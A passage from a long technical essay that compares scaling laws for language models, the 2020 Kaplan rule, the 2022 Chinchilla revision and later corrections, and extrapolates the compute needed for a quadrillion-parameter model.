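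In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the rule applied only to language. They trained transformers on small web images, video clips, images with captions and computer-generated mathematics problems. They converted each kind of data into a sequence of tokens, so that a model could predict the next piece of an image much as it would predict the next word.

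| Data | Size exponent |
|---|---|
| Language (from the earlier paper) | 0.73 |
| Images | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Images with captions | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Video | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 |

Henighan and colleagues had not expected the exponents to be so similar, and summarized them as about 0.7. At that value, the best amount of data grows roughly as N^0.4. Since every exponent was above 0.6, they argued that data should grow no faster than N^(2/3). The critic of the 2021 forecast used this upper limit, adding two orders of magnitude of training for every three of size.

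The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two papers share seven authors and much of their method. Both leave out embedding parameters, and both find the best size by comparing points along training curves. An error in that method could have affected every row of the table. Henighan and colleagues also warned that they had not yet trained models in the range where the rule calls for far fewer tokens than parameters, and a quadrillion-parameter model would be deep inside that range.

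They also found the crossing again with images and suggested a cause. Larger models learn more from each token, which is why it makes sense to use compute on size. But each token contains a limited amount to learn. Once a model is large enough to learn nearly all of it in a single pass, making the model larger helps little, and further progress requires more data. Nostalgebraist compares the model to a machine in a quarry, which can be improved to dig out stone faster but can't dig out more than the quarry holds.

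In this account, the size exponent should fall somewhere near the crossing, and compute should start to go into data. Nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 had nearly reached that point, and inferred that training on text alone would not stay productive much beyond it because little more good text was available. Developers did shift toward data, but the pessimism about text was premature, since they now train some models on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3 processed.

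One forecaster had already built the warning into a projection. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* sets the compute law aside and extrapolates with another formula from Kaplan and colleagues, which predicts the loss from size and data together:

L = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103

The essay's author assumes that models beyond about a trillion parameters, where this formula and the compute law begin to conflict, process each token only once. (Smaller models need several passes, so the projection understates GPT-3's compute about sixfold.) With a single pass, reaching a given loss with the least compute requires data to grow as N^0.74. Compute then grows as N^1.74, so model size grows as compute to the power 0.57. For a quadrillion parameters, the formula gives about 190 trillion tokens and 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP, which is a hundred times what the simple rule gives and about four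 times the critic's rough figure. The author admitted that something unforeseen might happen where the two laws meet, but a forecaster in 2021 who took the published warning seriously would have ended up close to the critic's figure.

### The status of the 2020 rule today

Both 2020 papers have been superseded as guides to model size. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the size exponent to about 0.5 in 2022. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) confirmed the revision and traced most of the difference to the omission of embedding parameters in experiments with small models. Projections that still use C^0.73 will make future models too large and give them too little training text.

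The 2020 formula that combines size and data also performed worse in a later comparison than the formula Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the 2020 formula to runs that all had the same number of tokens per parameter, then used it to predict runs with other ratios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, it averaged 0.50, against 0.78 for the 2022 formula. Part of the gap came from fits in which the software left some constants at their starting values. *Skaling* (2026) keeps the 2020 formula's way of linking size and data but combines it with the exponents from the 2022 formula. On one full set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the 2022 formula's.

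## The 2022 revision: parameters and data grow together

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a rule that replaced the 2020 one. They found that when compute grows tenfold, the best model becomes about three times as large and needs about three times as much text. The two rules differ little for small models, but under the new one, a quadrillion parameters would be optimal only with about 12,000 times as much compute as under the old one.

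Developers had followed the older advice when building large models. Hoffmann and colleagues listed five of the largest dense models of the time, with between 137 and 530 billion parameters. None had trained on more than 300 billion tokens, and the largest had trained on 270 billion. By the new estimates, all five were too large for the compute used to train them.

### Three estimates of the exponent

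Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of these models had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 experiments had fewer than 100 million. The team estimated the size exponent from these results in three ways.

One estimate came from training curves. The team trained models of each size four times, for lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and lowered the learning rate over the planned length of each run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's size. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

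Another estimate came from the experiment with nine fixed budgets. The team fitted a parabola to each budget's U-shaped curve and took the model size at its lowest point. A power law fitted to the nine sizes had an exponent of 0.49.

The remaining estimate, 0.46, came from fitting a single formula for the loss to the final results of all the runs and using it to calculate the best size.

They also repeated each analysis on random samples of the data to see how much the exponent varied. The middle 80 percent of results ran from 0.488 to 0.502 for the training curves, from 0.462 to 0.534 for the fixed budgets, and from 0.454 to 0.455 for the formula. The last range is far too narrow for a few hundred runs, and it later turned out to have resulted from an error. The team repeated the fixed-budget analysis on two other collections of text and got exponents of 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer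 code.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

For comparison, DeepMind had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that it had already trained on 300 billion tokens with 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. For that budget, the 2020 rule gives a best size of about 800 billion parameters, while the three new estimates range from 40 to 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at the upper end of that range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It had as many layers as Gopher but half the width, and therefore a quarter of the parameters.

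Chinchilla did better on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 subjects and lost in four. Forecasters in a competition had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4 percent. On a reading comprehension test for high school students, Chinchilla scored 82.3 percent, compared with 47.9 for the 530-billion-parameter model, although the larger model had used about one and a half times as much compute.

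Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in having a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), a more precise stored copy of its parameters and a slightly different mix of text. In a side experiment with 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and the more precise copy lowered the loss on their own. Hoffmann and colleagues also cautioned that a model with four times as much training text is more likely to have seen some of the test material. These differences probably explain only part of the wide performance gap, so Gopher was almost certainly too large for its budget. But a single pair of runs at one budget is weak evidence about how the best size changes as budgets grow, so that part of the rule depends on the smaller models.

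### The loss formula and the best size

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited text. Training runs determine the five constants E, A, B, α and β.

The best size follows from the formula in a few steps. Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed compute budget leaves C/(6N) tokens for a model with N parameters. Substituting this for D gives the loss as a function of N alone:

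L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N reduces the size term and increases the data term. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and rearranging gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This condition has a simple meaning. Making the model 1 percent larger lowers the size term by α percent of its value, and giving up 1 percent of the text raises the data term by β percent of its value. At the best split, the two effects cancel. Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

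N = (αA / (βB))^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The size exponent is therefore β/(α+β), which is one half when α and β are equal and higher when β is larger.

### The error in the published constants

The exponent of 0.46 looks close to the other two, but the constants behind it imply that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind used 20.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind has never released the raw data from its fixed-budget runs (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026), so they recovered the data from a figure. Each point's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five whose models were trained on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses.

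The published formula fitted these points badly, for two reasons. The printed paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting software stopped before it found the best constants. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to trigger the software's stopping rule too early. The early stopping also explains the narrow range around the exponent. The replicators calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind researchers confirmed the early stopping.

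| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Size exponent | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

With the corrected constants, the formula agrees with the other two estimates and gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. It also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Gopher's limited text adds 0.13 nats to its predicted loss, while its limited size adds 0.05. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08, close to the balance that the derivation requires.

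The replication corrected one analysis and strengthened the overall result. It also gave a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. For training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the data were compatible with optimal ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Compute for a quadrillion parameters

At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, and the compute rule becomes

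C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Under the 2022 revision, compute-optimal training of a model with 100 trillion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP and 2 quadrillion tokens. A model with a quadrillion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP and 20 quadrillion tokens, and it is far from clear that so much text exists.

Hoffmann and colleagues' table of model sizes ends at 10 trillion parameters. The table below starts with their figures for that size and extrapolates from their growth between 1 and 10 trillion. The last row comes from the corrected formula.

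| Basis | Compute for 10 trillion | Compute for 100 trillion | Compute for 1 quadrillion | Tokens for 1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 20 quadrillion |
| Training curves | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^32 | 22 quadrillion |
| Fixed budgets | 1.8 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^32 | 35 quadrillion |
| Formula, original constants | 8.6 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^31 | 2.0 × 10^33 | 330 quadrillion |
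| Formula, corrected constants | 8.7 × 10^27 | 7.7 × 10^29 | 6.9 × 10^31 | 12 quadrillion |

Apart from the row with the faulty constants, the estimates for a quadrillion parameters lie within a factor of about three of each other. The real uncertainty is larger, because the estimates all come from one team's training runs and assume that the same power law continues. If the best ratio at that scale were between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter, training would take between 2.4 × 10^31 and 2.4 × 10^32 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets, which would raise the estimates.

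The revision makes the 2021 forecast look much worse than its critic had claimed. Under the new rule, a quadrillion-parameter model takes about 380 million times GPT-3's compute, rather than the critic's million times. At GPT-3's price per FLOP, the training run would cost $1.9 quadrillion, many times the world economy's yearly output. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, it would reach the required level in about 2033, compared with 2029 for the critic's figure.

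For a given compute budget, the rule gives a smaller model. The best model for the critic's budget of 3 × 10^29 FLOP would have 50 trillion parameters. For Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, the best dense model would have about 420 billion parameters, compared with 2 trillion under the critic's rule.

Under the corrected formula, the lower-compute option from the 2021 debate, a quadrillion parameters trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, would also achieve little. The size term almost vanishes, at 0.003 nats, but the data term stays at 0.13, the same as for Gopher. The predicted loss is 1.95 nats, against 1.97 for Chinchilla, which took about a three-thousandth of the compute. A model with 110 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would match the quadrillion-parameter model with 1,300 times less compute. The formula may even underestimate the larger model's loss, since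 the five runs it could not fit had the least text per parameter and unusually high losses.

Training the model properly would help, but the formula isn't precise enough to show by how much. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, it predicts a loss of 1.823 nats for a quadrillion parameters and 1.846 for 10 trillion. That difference is smaller than the standard error of E, and the larger model would need about 8,000 times more compute. A small change in loss can still accompany a large change in ability, so the small predicted difference doesn't prove that the larger model would be useless.

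### Why the 2020 exponent was higher

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two rules to the learning-rate schedule. They argued that Kaplan and colleagues had measured loss partway through long runs, when the learning rate was still high, and that this made short training look worse than it is. The explanation is plausible, and a mismatched schedule does raise the loss, but Hoffmann and colleagues never tested whether it changes the exponent.

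Two studies from 2024 found that it mostly doesn't. Pearce and Song looked instead at how each team had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which grows more slowly than the rest of a model. By the formula Pearce and Song fitted to DeepMind's model designs, a model with 1 million parameters outside the table has 5.7 million in total, and one with 100 million outside it has 122 million. A hundredfold increase outside the table is only a 21-fold increase in the total. Leaving the table out therefore makes the best size appear to rise more steeply than it does, but only among small models.

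To see how much this mattered, Pearce and Song used the 2022 loss formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 experiments. When they estimated the exponent again without counting the embedding table, they got 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to the 2020 value of 0.73. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the table.

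*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Tomer Porian and colleagues, tested the difference at a larger scale, with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They started with a close copy of the 2020 set-up and corrected it step by step, using two collections of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
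|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counts the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortens the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matches the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tunes batch size, learning rate and optimizer, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for each item in the vocabulary. Omitting it understates the compute by about 10 percent in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. The learning rate rose during the first 3,000 updates, called the warmup. This took about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have had in their entire training. The large batches caused a similar problem, because small models used up their budgets after a few hundred updates.

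All three faults made the best models at small budgets look smaller than they were. The distortion faded as budgets grew, so the best size seemed to rise faster than it did, and extrapolating the rule extended this error to models far larger than those tested. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate decay, but it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 without any decay.

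Porian and colleagues started from a reproduction of the unadjusted 2020 fit, which had an exponent of 0.88. When they kept the tuned settings but restored the old compute count and the long warmup, they got 0.72, close to the adjusted value of 0.73. This suggests that Pearce and Song found a large part of the explanation but not all of it. Porian and colleagues also say that the 2020 experiments on images and video, which had seemed to confirm the rule, had the same faults in compute counting and warmup.

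Porian and colleagues' runs were much smaller than DeepMind's, and they tuned their settings for models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favored that ratio. They concluded from the tuning results that the effect was probably small. Their final fit, extended to Chinchilla's compute, gave a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

### Uncertain parameter counts

The parameter counts reported for the 2022 experiments are uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the size of all 50 models in DeepMind's list from their published layers, widths and other dimensions. The standard formula's results differed from the reported figures for every model, by 7.4 percent on average and by as much as 15.2 percent. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer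 instead of the usual four, matched the reported figures for 44 models. The researchers could not tell which counts DeepMind had used in its analysis, so they repeated the corrected fit with the reported counts and both recalculated sets.

The choice did not significantly change any of the five constants, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute. A quadrillion-parameter model would use about eight orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla. If the ratio kept falling at that rate, it would end up between 10 and 15, close to the 12 tokens per parameter that the corrected formula gives.

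Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see which errors would make the rule fail. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets, so the size exponent did not change. Random errors mostly made the results less certain. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model had a larger effect, because a few million extra parameters matter much more in a small model than in a large one. The best ratio then rose or fell with compute. Errors that exaggerated or compressed the differences between small and large models had a similar effect.

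These results fit the explanation of the 2020 exponent, since leaving out the embedding table is close to subtracting a fixed amount from every model's parameter count. But the study covers only errors in the parameter counts. It reuses the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the figure, so it can't reveal a problem in the training runs.

### Checks from 2026

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the method of fitting a parabola to the losses at each fixed budget, which Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others have adopted. A parabola is symmetric, but a real loss curve is symmetric only if α equals β. Otherwise the parabola's lowest point lies slightly to one side of the true one. If experimenters test model sizes centered on the true optimum at every budget, the error is the same factor each time and the exponent stays correct. If the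 sizes drift away from the optimum as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too. Published curves from DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek all show signs of such drift.

In practice, the method wastes a moderate amount of money. For Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, it gave an optimal amount of text about 60 percent larger than a direct fit of the loss formula did. Czech and colleagues estimate that a developer who followed it would waste 6.5 percent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. For DeepMind's runs, extended to Chinchilla's budget, they put the waste at 38 percent, and at 12.5 percent after they removed poorly placed runs. They recommend fitting the loss formula instead, which is the method that went wrong in 2022. They make it more reliable by having the software search only for α and β and using ordinary algebra to find the best values of the other three constants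 for each pair.

Others have asked whether the formula has the right shape. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares it with a small neural network that learns to predict the loss from N and D, using the same 245 recovered points. The network predicts the losses more accurately, but its best split is close to that of the formula, whose size exponent is 0.513. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) tests a formula that also includes the batch size, and finds that its best model sizes agree with those of the 2022 formula only over a narrow range of budgets. The paper takes this as a reason to distrust the new formula for choosing model size. Still, two formulas that describe similar data can lead to different recommendations outside the range of that data.

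The same problem arises within a single formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's. They found many. When projected to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of the spread came from software that had not found the best fit, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the optimum still differed 75-fold. These figures concern the loss and not the best model size, which may be more stable. But a quadrillion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 40 billion times the compute of the largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets, far beyond the 300-fold projection in these tests.

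## How errors grow when the fits are extrapolated

The 2020 and 2022 rules for model size give similar answers at compute budgets small enough for experiments. For 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated a best size of 2.86 billion parameters from their own training curves and 4.68 billion, or 1.6 times as many, from the 2020 rule. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss. When a forecaster extends the same rules to a quadrillion parameters, the resulting compute estimates differ by a factor of 12,000.

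Most of that growth comes from the gap between their size exponents, and smaller errors in the exponent grow in the same way.

### An error in the size exponent

Suppose experiments establish that N₀ parameters is the best size for a budget of C₀. If the best size grows as C^a, then in base-ten logarithms

log N = log N₀ + a × log(C/C₀)

The factor log(C/C₀) is the distance of the extrapolation in orders of magnitude. An error in a shifts log N by that error times the distance. Over eight orders of magnitude, an exponent that is 0.05 too high makes log N too high by 0.4, which overestimates model size by a factor of 2.5.

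A forecaster who starts from a size and wants the compute has to solve the equation the other way:

log(C/C₀) = log(N/N₀) / a

Solving for C means dividing log N by the exponent a, so when a is near 0.5, an error in log N becomes an error about twice as large in log C.

An extrapolation should start from the best model size for a given compute budget. The largest fixed budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and their training curves put the best size for it at about 5 billion parameters. Their largest model had 16 billion parameters, but training a model that size on this budget would leave only 31 billion tokens, or two per parameter. A forecaster who started from 16 billion would get 1.2 × 10^31 FLOP for a quadrillion parameters, a tenth of the right answer under the rule.

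The table starts from 5 billion parameters at 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varies only the exponent. The middle column uses the budget that the critic of the 2021 forecast arrived at.

| Size exponent | Best size for 3 × 10^29 FLOP | Compute for a quadrillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 20 trillion | 1.8 × 10^33 FLOP |
| 0.48 | 35 trillion | 3.3 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 0.50 | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP |
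| 0.52 | 72 trillion | 4.7 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 0.55 | 126 trillion | 1.3 × 10^31 FLOP |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the best size changes by a factor of 6 and the compute by a factor of about 140. Besiroglu and colleagues gave their corrected exponent a standard error of 0.02. An error of that size in either direction, as in the rows for 0.48 and 0.52, changes the size by a factor of 2 and the compute by a factor of 7. Predicting the best size for a known budget is therefore much safer than predicting the budget for a chosen size, which was the subject of the 2021 debate.

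Small errors in the exponent are hard to rule out because the nine fixed budgets cover only 2.7 orders of magnitude. If a line were drawn through the best model sizes at just the lowest and highest budgets, and the upper size were 10 percent too large, the exponent would be 0.015 too high and the predicted compute for a quadrillion parameters would be 2.5 times too low. Using all nine budgets reduces such an error but doesn't remove it. A fitted line is also most certain near the middle of its data, and measured from there, the extrapolation is about one order of magnitude longer than the table assumes.

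### Four rules for a quadrillion parameters

Meta used the fixed-budget method to choose the size of its flagship Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes experiments with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The team fitted a power law to the best number of tokens at each budget and extended it to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. The finished model has 405 billion parameters.

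The next table compares that fit with the three earlier rules. All entries are for dense models. The Llama 3 row assumes that model size and training text grow by the same factor beyond Meta's extrapolated point.

| Rule | Formula | Largest run behind it | Best size for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Compute for a quadrillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law | N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.73 | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP |
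| Critic's rule, 2021 | C = 3.14 × 10^23 × (N / 175 billion)^(5/3) | No fit; starts from GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 trillion | 6 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 2022 rule, 20 tokens per parameter | C = 120 × N² | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 560 billion | 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Llama 3 | C = 3.8 × 10^25 × (N / 402 billion)² | 10^22 FLOP | 402 billion | 2.4 × 10^32 FLOP |

The compute column spans a factor of 24,000, while the best model sizes for Llama 3's budget span a factor of about 40. The spread is wider than the present disagreement because it includes the 2020 law, which is known to be wrong, and the critic's rule, which was never fitted to data. The two rules still in use differ by a factor of two.

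That agreement depends partly on the assumption of equal growth. If model size grew as C^0.47 beyond Meta's point, the Llama 3 entry would rise to 6.4 × 10^32 FLOP. The fitting method also matters. Czech and colleagues found that Meta's parabolas overstated the best amount of text by about 60 percent. Correcting for this would give roughly 10 trillion tokens for Llama 3's budget and a model of about 600 billion parameters, or 17 tokens per parameter, which is close to the 2022 rule.

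All of these projections go far beyond their data. The compute that the 2020 law assigns to a quadrillion parameters is 6.9 orders of magnitude above its largest run. The gap is 10.6 orders of magnitude for the 2022 rule and 10.4 for Llama 3. Rules that call for more text require more compute at a quadrillion parameters, so they have to be extrapolated further.

### Curvature

The formulas above assume a straight line on logarithmic axes, but Hoffmann and colleagues reported signs that the line bends. In an appendix, they took the best model at each level of compute, split these points into three groups from low to high compute, and fitted a line to each group. The line fitted to very small models gave different predictions from those fitted to larger ones, and the best model size grew more slowly at high budgets. The researchers kept the straight line for their projections but warned that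 it might still overestimate the best size of very large models.

A bend too slight to notice in the experiments can greatly change the forecast. Suppose the exponent is 0.50 at 3 × 10^21 FLOP and falls by 0.01 with every tenfold increase in compute. On a log-log plot, the best model size at the middle of the nine fixed budgets' range would then be just 2 percent above a straight line between the sizes at the smallest and largest budgets. But the compute required for a quadrillion parameters would rise from 1.2 × 10^32 to 3.4 × 10^33 FLOP, 28 times as much.

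However, the evidence for a continuing bend is weak. Hoffmann and colleagues used the curvature to explain why their loss formula gave a lower exponent than their other methods, but the corrected fit removed most of that gap. Faults in the set-up of small training runs, like those behind the 2020 exponent, can also produce apparent curvature, and their effect fades as budgets grow. If the bend in the 2022 data has a similar cause, the exponent should level off.

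### Parameter counts and model shapes

Counting different parameters can change the exponent even when the models and their losses stay the same. Saunders, Ren and He (2026) show this in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* with one set of small runs. They trained spiking networks, whose units pass each other on-or-off signals instead of continuous numbers. The models had 58 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained at four budgets between 3 × 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. The two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back hold between 15 and 67 percent of the models' parameters.

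The first two columns below give their results. The last extends each exponent to a quadrillion parameters from the best size at 10^19 FLOP.

| Parameters counted | Size exponent | Compute for a quadrillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither table | 0.75 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Output table only | 0.62 | 8 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Both tables | 0.56 | 1 × 10^30 FLOP |

The tables would be a negligible share of a quadrillion-parameter model, so all three rows describe practically the same model, yet they differ by a factor of nearly 600. The same distortion explains much of the gap between the 2020 and 2022 rules. Counting both tables reduces it but doesn't make an extrapolation from 10^19 FLOP reliable. When the team dropped one budget at a time, the exponent ranged from 0.53 to 0.62, which changes the last entry by a factor of about 40.

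Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, made a different recommendation about counting parameters. They fitted their formula once with the tables and once without, then used each fit to predict the loss of a larger model with 25.1 billion parameters. The prediction without the tables had less than a quarter of the error of the prediction with them. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns the best model size rather than the loss. A forecaster who combines exponents from several papers should still check that they all count parameters the same way.

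N also does not capture a model's shape. Like Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, Li and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth while holding size constant and found a broad range in which the loss hardly changed. They recommend keeping the ratio fixed as models grow, even if its value isn't quite the best. If the ratio drifts, some of its effect will appear in the size exponent. In Saunders and colleagues' runs, width divided by depth rose from 38 to 53 between the smallest and largest models. In 2025, McLeish and colleagues released the Gemstones models for studying width and depth separately. They reported that the recommendations drawn from a scaling law can depend heavily on which models are included in the fit.

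### Architectures that change the exponent

Most improvements to a network's design save the same fraction of compute at every scale, so they shift the curve of loss against compute without changing its slope. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions that change the exponent for how fast the avoidable part of the loss falls as compute grows. This exponent is separate from the size exponent.

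Chen and colleagues' most effective change is to deepen the network late in training by passing each token through additional copies of its middle block of layers. Early training therefore takes less compute, and the full depth is available later, when networks tend to learn more complex patterns. An ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10^20 FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. They project that it would need 2.7 times as much at 10^25 FLOP.

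Saunders and colleagues observed both kinds of effect in one comparison. Replacing a standard transformer with the recurrent design that their spiking models use raised the loss by about 0.16 nats at every budget. Adding spiking to that design raised the loss by a further 0.34 nats at the lowest budget but only 0.23 at the highest.

A changed loss exponent affects a forecast of model size less than an error in the size exponent does. If the advantage reported by Chen and colleagues kept growing at the projected rate, it would be roughly sixfold at 10^32 FLOP. That advantage would reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, but not the compute needed to train a given number of parameters. New designs could also change the best model size for a compute budget, and exponents fitted to today's transformers cannot account for that.

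### Farseer and the ratio of text to size

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company StepFun and several universities, argue that the 2022 loss formula has the wrong form. In that formula, the part of the loss due to limited text shrinks at the same rate in models of every size as training text is added. Their replacement, Farseer, lets that rate depend on N.

They trained about 1,000 models. The main fit covers 21 sizes from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters, each with many different amounts of text between 1 and 512 billion tokens. To isolate the effect of text, they took one model size at a time and subtracted the loss at 1.41 times D tokens from the loss at D tokens. The subtraction cancels everything that depends on size alone. On logarithmic axes, the differences for each size lay close to a straight line, but the slope changed with size. The team fitted smooth curves to these slopes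 and to the matching coefficients, subtracted the resulting text term from the measured losses, and fitted what was left as a function of N. The result is

L = e^(−0.021 × N^0.169 − 0.091) + e^(88.01 × N^−0.1 − 6.287) × D^−A

A = e^(0.424 − 0.124 × N^0.123)

Here, L is the average prediction error per character. The exponent A falls from 0.42 for the smallest fitted model to 0.21 for the largest. The formula has nine constants, compared with five in the 2022 formula.

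Li and colleagues conclude from Farseer that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. They consider a ratio of 20 about right between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP but too low for larger budgets. If the ratio rises, the best model size grows with compute to a power below one half, so a quadrillion-parameter model needs more compute than at a fixed ratio. Refits by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the corrected 2022 formula implies the opposite, that the ratio falls as compute grows.

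Li and colleagues cite the high token-to-parameter ratios of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 as support. This is weak evidence, because developers often train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal so that it costs less to run. Qwen3-1.7B trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter and Qwen3-8B on about 4,500, so within that family the ratio falls as compute rises. Meta's extrapolated ratio of 41 is more relevant because it came from a search for the compute-optimal model size, though the method may have inflated it.

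In a 2026 online discussion of future model sizes, one participant recommended Farseer over the 2022 formula because the 2022 experiments were so small. A forecaster replied that Farseer also extrapolates from runs of up to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and that a fairly stable ratio was a more natural default. The forecaster's figure is right. By the 6ND rule, the largest runs in Farseer's main fit used about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, only slightly more than the largest fixed compute budget in the 2022 experiments.

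The participant then examined Farseer's published data. The 2022 formula explained 99.17 percent of the variation in loss, but its remaining errors followed a pattern that would arise by chance about twice in a billion cases. This suggests that the formula misses something within the tested range, though the participant was not sure that Farseer's nine constants were the right remedy. The pattern does not show whether Farseer describes larger models better.

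Farseer's formula clearly fails at a quadrillion parameters. Unlike the 2022 formula, it has no constant for the loss that no model can avoid. As the parameter count N grows, its first term shrinks toward zero, and so does A, so the amount of text stops mattering. The printed constants give a loss of about 0.45 for the largest fitted model. For a quadrillion parameters, they give 0.0306 with 300 billion tokens and 0.0305 with 20 quadrillion. Neither result is believable, because 67,000 times more text should improve a model of any size by more than 0.3 percent, and no model could predict ordinary writing with almost no error.

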